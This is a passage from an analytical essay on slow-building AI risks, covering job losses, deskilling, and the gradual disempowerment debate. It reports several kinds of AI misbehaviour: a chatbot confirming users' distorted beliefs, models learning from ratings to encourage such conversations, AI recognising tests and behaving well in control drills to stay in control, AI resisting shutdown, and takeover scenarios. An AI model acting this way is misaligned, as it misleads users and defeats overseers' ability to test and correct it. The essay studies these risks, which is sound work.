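IRGC's definition also assumes that pressure builds slowly, and experts disagree about whether it does with AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects occur. A hospital has to decide who is liable when a system makes a mistake, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff before a better model makes much difference to how many people it employs. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first put electric motors in buildings designed around a single steam engine.

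French firms fit this account fairly well, because most were using generative AI before they expected it to change how many people they needed. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, they expected greater productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

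But the pace may not stay slow. An organisation that has spent years rearranging its work around AI can install a better model in an afternoon, so later advances may spread much faster than early ones. Firms founded around AI have no old procedures to replace. Speed matters because retirement and new hiring can absorb a gradual decline in an occupation but not a sudden one. If machines take over a quarter of the work in an occupation over ten years, retirements at 2.5 per cent a year cover the reduction. If the same reduction happens over two years, retirements cover only a fifth of it, and employers will want to dismiss people.

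Kapoor and his co-authors recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. IRGC's advice is similar, but it recommended resilience because collapse may come without warning, whereas Kapoor and his co-authors expect institutions to have time to adapt, provided they use it. Their argument is stronger for employment than for a lake near its tipping point. A government that learns in 2028 that it has underestimated AI's effect on jobs can still adjust taxes, benefits and training, unless employment is by then changing much faster than Kapoor and his co-authors expect.

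### Who would be responsible

An early step in IRGC's 2013 procedure is to draw the boundaries of the system, and who is responsible for the problem depends on where officials draw them. If the system is the labour market, the labour ministry is responsible. But AI developers and the firms that buy from them cause the job losses, the education ministry decides what young people learn, and the finance ministry pays for benefits. The central bank can raise or lower demand across the economy but cannot make firms hire junior accountants. IRGC's claim that dividing responsibility leads to neglect fits this case better than it fitted the Newfoundland cod, where one minister could have cut the quota.

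A legislature could make one ministry responsible for assessing job losses caused by AI each year, with the power to demand data from other ministries and from employers. That ministry would then have to answer for inaction if the figures got worse, even though it would not control AI.

### What to monitor

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act to fill the gap in the data. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results. The bill went to the Senate's labour committee. If Congress does not pass it before the present term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

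Counting unfilled positions is the most useful part because employers have mostly been cutting back on hiring. But the bill relies on firms to explain their decisions, and they may not know the reasons or may prefer not to give them. New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and months later no employer had answered yes. A company can also have a motive to overstate AI's role, since investors may prefer to hear that it is replacing people with AI rather than that it is short of customers.

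Payroll records avoid this problem because they show what employers did, regardless of what they say. Statistical agencies could publish hiring by age and occupation each month, and compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. They should also publish workers' share of national income. In the table, this share falls from 99 to 86 per cent while wages are still rising steeply, so it gives an earlier warning than wages do. However, a fall in the share would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The share had been falling gradually in the United States for years before generative AI existed, which economists attribute to globalisation and the growth of dominant firms, among other causes.

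### Setting a trigger

The Hawley–Warner bill would collect data but not oblige anyone to act on them. Under planned adaptive regulation, a measured result would trigger a review or a change of policy. Governments already do this with unemployment. Claudia Sahm, a former economist at the US central bank, proposed in 2019 that the government automatically send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year.

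That rule works for recessions but would miss a slow loss of jobs. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 per cent and rises by 0.4 points every year. It is never half a point higher than a year earlier, so the payments never start, even though unemployment reaches 8 per cent after ten years. The rule has creeping normality built into it, because the baseline it uses rises along with unemployment.

A fixed threshold avoids this. Some American states extend unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 6.5 per cent and is at least a tenth higher than in one of the previous two years. In the same example, that threshold would be met after about six years. It would still miss people who take a worse job or stay at university because nobody will hire them, since neither group counts as unemployed. For AI, a better trigger would compare young people's employment in exposed and less exposed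 occupations with a fixed pre-pandemic baseline.

Even then, the outcome could depend on the choice of data. If a ministry had agreed to act once the gap reached 10 percentage points, the ADP records would have triggered action by 2024, with a gap of 13.2 points, but the household survey, with a gap of 2.2, would not. It would be sensible to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A gap in one source could trigger funding for research and for subsidies to firms that train beginners, which would do some good even if AI were not the cause. Larger and more permanent measures, such as a change in the tax system, could require a gap in several sources over a longer period.

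### Paying for resilience

The existing safety net suits layoffs better than a slowdown in hiring. Unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent work, so it helps a call-centre worker whose employer closes but not a graduate who can't find a first job. Help for people shut out of work would have to depend on something other than work history, such as age or an offer of training.

It would also need another source of money if the loss became large. Income taxes and social contributions provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from wages. A large fall in workers' share of income would therefore reduce revenue just as more people needed support. Governments could prepare by deciding in advance how they would tax profits or capital more heavily if the share fell below a set level. Business owners would object, but they would find the plan harder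 to defeat before the fall, while they still depend on many workers and do not yet know how much they stand to gain.

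## Testing the framework on the loss of human agency to AI

Being needed gives workers influence as well as wages. They can strike, refuse an order or leave for a competitor, so employers and governments have to take some account of what they want. If AI does their work instead, they may lose that influence along with their pay. Human agency, in this broad sense, is people's ability to judge for themselves and to have their judgement affect what happens. It can erode when individuals lose skills or let a machine judge for them, and when institutions stop answering to people because they no longer need them to take part.

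Losing a skill does not always reduce agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. But an institution may need a skill that most individuals can do without. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack GPS.

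### Doctors without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In an August 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors who had got used to this help did worse without it.

A study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. Before that, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning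 Network reports a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this six-point fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out, although the researchers took age and sex into account. In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the original rate. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. If it helped in Poland too, either the doctors had lost more skill than AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Healthcare in Europe quotes one of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, suggesting that the unassisted examinations in those trials may not have been typical. If the doctors in the trials were already used to AI, the trials would have overstated its benefit.

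Another result counts slightly against a general loss of skill. The Hospitalist reports that among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before AI was introduced and 1.92 after. If doctors had been looking less carefully, they should have missed some of these adenomas too. The study is still a good reason to expect some loss of skill within months, even among experts. It does not show that the loss lasts, because the data end while AI was still in use.

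### People who let a chatbot decide

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied judgement rather than skill, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for each. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe.

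Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. Even at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to a romantic partner, sent them, and later expressed regret in remarks such as "it wasn't me".

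These figures are better for comparing subjects than for estimating totals. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but random ratings would do so in about 62 per cent if all four levels were equally common. Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. But people who act on bad advice seldom return to tell the chatbot, so the study probably missed some of the actual harm.

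The most worrying finding for a slow hazard is that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. If developers train a model on such ratings, it may learn to encourage more of these conversations, creating an amplifying feedback. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and different people may have started leaving ratings. Developers can train against the pattern once they have measured it. The study looked at single conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgement weakens over months of use.

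### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument about institutions, which is that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that these systems serve people reasonably well at present, though not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, and they think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers cannot ignore all of them for long.

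If AI does the work, institutions no longer need human workers, and people also have less power to steer those institutions deliberately. A strike achieves little at a firm that does not need the strikers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force might obey the order. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

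Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Remedies can also backfire. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The plan to tax capital more heavily as wages shrink has this drawback.

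In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure even land, energy or food, and may die out.

Much of this argument rests on analogy, particularly with states that live on oil revenue and so need their citizens less. The analogy supports it only partly. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its people heavily. Established institutions may therefore survive the loss of one support, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove several at once.

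### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people will own the machines. If wages disappear, income will go to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. Power might then be concentrated in a few people, but humanity would not lose it. The essay guesses that humanity losing power while AI does what its makers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

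Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how much they collect or how they spend it. But the example also weakens the defenders' case, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded one in 1649 and drove out another in 1688. Rule by a few owners would still be a loss of agency for nearly everyone else, so the objection bears more on who would be responsible than on whether most people should worry.

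The essay also asks why handing over decisions should be bad if AI makes them better than people do. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia. The disagreement is partly about values, since some people would want to govern themselves even if they did it less well than AI. It also matters whom the AI serves, because a system that faithfully carries out a ministry's instructions may not serve the people the ministry deals with.

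In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the hypothesis leaves out resistance. He points out that its feedbacks all make matters worse, as though people would watch passively. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled workers now affected by AI may organise more effectively than earlier generations did. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

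He is right that damping feedback exists, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the strikers' work. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when many people may not yet see a reason to resist.

### Why it may be hard to go back

The economic models of job losses had no second stable state, but the loss of skill can create one. Suppose a public office decides benefit claims using either its staff or an AI system, whichever makes more correct decisions. Staff who practise every day get 90 claims in 100 right, and staff who have not practised for ten years get 60 right.

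| Stage | AI decides correctly | Staff would decide correctly | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | 85 | 90 | Staff |
| At the handover | 91 | 90 | AI |
| Ten years later | 91 | 60 | AI |
| After the AI's results worsen | 75 | 60 | AI |

The AI's results might worsen because the law or the public's wishes have changed and the system has not kept up. Even if they fell well below the level at which the office would once have preferred its staff, the office would keep the AI because its staff had become worse still. Returning the work to staff would mean accepting bad decisions while people relearned it. One office could avoid this by hiring experienced people from another, but if every office had come to rely on AI in the same way, there would be nobody to hire and few people able to teach.

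The first years in this example also fit IRGC's claim that trial and error misleads people. The handover improved the office's decisions, so nobody had a reason to object. 80,000 Hours describes the same pattern in companies and politics, where early adopters of AI succeed and their rivals copy them. The erosion would be hard to see because nobody is using the ability being lost.

No single authority is responsible either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Every firm, ministry and user hands over a little control, most of them for good reasons.

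The size of the loss fits IRGC's definition less well. Absolute disempowerment would easily qualify as a catastrophe, but relative disempowerment might involve no deaths and a growing economy, in which case it would not qualify.

### Looking for the point of no return

The tipping point would be the moment when people could no longer take back control. It is difficult to observe because it depends on what would happen if they tried. An institution could pass it while every service was working well, and no one would find out until an attempt to change course failed.

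Statistical signs of critical slowing down are little help, because nobody has a long record of a stable system to compare with. The trend in chatbot conversations covers about a year, during which both the models and their users were changing. A democracy that votes every four years would need 200 years to produce 50 data points.

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method that needs no long record. Experts would map which advances in AI depend on which others, then look for milestones that would make many others possible. Cremer and Whittlestone called these milestones "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Unlike statistics, the method can cover events that have never happened, but it relies on the experts' map being right. It was also meant to detect important changes in AI and its effects, while the tipping point here depends equally on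 what people can still do.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that side too, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how complex laws have become, and what role AI plays in courts. They list the location of any tipping points as an open research question. Their measures would show how far people have handed over control, but not whether they could take it back.

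A more direct test would be to take back control on a small scale. An office could switch off its AI for a week each year and measure how many days its staff needed before they were deciding claims as well as they used to. If recovery took two days one year, five the next and the whole week after that, the increase would be a clear warning. The Polish colonoscopy study comes close to such a test, but it did not measure recovery.

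A drill of this kind tests people's skill better than it tests their power, because a supplier that cooperates with a one-week shutdown may still go to court over a permanent one. The AI may also behave differently in a drill. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A system trying to stay in control could therefore let people succeed in every drill.

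### When the governors erode too

IRGC assumes that competent people will carry out its procedures, and this is where its framework fits the loss of agency worst. Reliance on AI could weaken a government's ability to read a scientific report and cut a quota, whereas overfishing off Newfoundland did not make the fisheries minister less able to do either.

The 2018 procedure could go wrong at every stage even if an organisation followed every step. The organisation might have AI describe the system and write the scenarios. Its board, which is supposed to set the goals, might ask AI what the goals should be. AI could then compare the strategies, collect the data and draft the review. The board would approve each document, as the procedure requires, but perhaps none of its members could tell whether the advice was good.

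Fisher and Sandberg's idea of reflexivity covers only part of this, because their examples mostly concern how the public responds to a government's actions. Here, the system changes the government's own ability to notice and correct mistakes.

Planned adaptive regulation has a related weakness, because it leaves decisions for later. Waiting makes sense for air pollution, where the people who review a limit are at least as capable as those who set it. With AI, later reviewers may have better data but less independent judgement, or less power to act on what they find. Some decisions should therefore come earlier than IRGC's approach suggests.

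A legislature could, for example, let an AI system decide benefit claims for three years, then renew the permission only if the benefits office had shown that its staff could still do the work. Supporters of the system would have to make the case for keeping it, and if the legislature did nothing, staff would decide the claims again. But such renewals can become a formality. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

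The problem is not hopeless, because institutions do not all weaken at the same rate. A court that uses little AI can still check a ministry that uses a lot. AI might also make some governors more capable, for instance by explaining a long bill to members of parliament who would otherwise vote on it without reading it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on this possibility when it argues that society can deal with the problems as they emerge, with AI's help. That may well be true early on, but the argument becomes less reliable as people lose the ability to check AI's help.

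### Resilience as the ability to take over again

IRGC's preference for resilience can still help here if it means preserving human skill and the power to reverse decisions. To preserve pilots' skill, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have them fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover a plane quickly from trouble.

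Keeping staff in practice means more mistakes while the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the staff of the benefits office keep deciding a tenth of the claims, and that this is enough practice for them to get 80 in 100 right. If the AI gets 91 in 100 right, the office as a whole gets 89.9 right, about one more mistake per 100 claims than if the AI decided them all. In return, the office can go back to its staff as soon as the AI's score falls below 80, rather than waiting until it falls below 60.

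The people whose claims the staff handle bear that burden, which would be harder to accept in medicine. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 when they used AI, though a difference that small could be due to chance. A hospital could avoid choosing which patients go without AI by having the doctor examine everyone unaided first, then turn on the AI for a second look. That takes longer and so costs more money, but it avoids the missed growths.

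To make use of its staff's skills, an office also needs the legal right to overrule the system, records that people can read, and a contract that lets it leave the supplier. A firm that pays for all this may lose business to one that does not, which is the free-riding problem again. A rule that binds every firm would help within a country, but Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Companies and countries have more reason to get around a limit the more it costs them.

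It also matters which system people make resilient. Backup data centres and spare suppliers would help an AI-run service survive a storm or a cyberattack, but they would also make the service harder for people to switch off.

### How slow, and how unnoticed

IRGC's framework is meant for risks that build up over a long time, but some well-informed people think there is little time left. Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*, Forbes Australia). In *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and anyone who wants to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

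Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires AI that powerful, the two figures imply that he gives such AI about a 30 per cent chance of taking over. These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases. But Christiano has led safety research at OpenAI, and Kulveit and colleagues cite him as having argued in 2019 that a sudden loss of control was unlikely, so he has not always expected the worst.

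On Christiano's timetable, much of IRGC's advice would come too late. A five-year review would happen two years after the period he is worried about. The danger would also be closer to an acute trigger than to slow pressure, and preventing it would depend on controlling a few companies' most capable systems. Gradual erosion would still matter, because a society that has already handed its security forces and public services to AI has fewer ways to resist a takeover. Christiano added that AI resisting a shutdown could cause confusion about whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Most people might therefore struggle to recognise even a fast takeover while it was happening.

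The general issue, by contrast, has now been noticed. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported a dispute among AI companies over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Some people at Anthropic reportedly believed that AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

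Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks giving it more freedom is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

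Company heads have argued in public about a deliberate handover to AI, so that risk does not fit IRGC's condition that its growth is hardly noticeable. A gradual handover, one task at a time, is harder to notice. A benefits office might let AI check forms one year, rank claims the next, and later decide all but the disputed ones. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear at the start and end of that sequence but much less clear in the middle. Governments could make the build-up easier to see by publishing a register of the decisions they have delegated to AI, with the date when a person last overruled each system.
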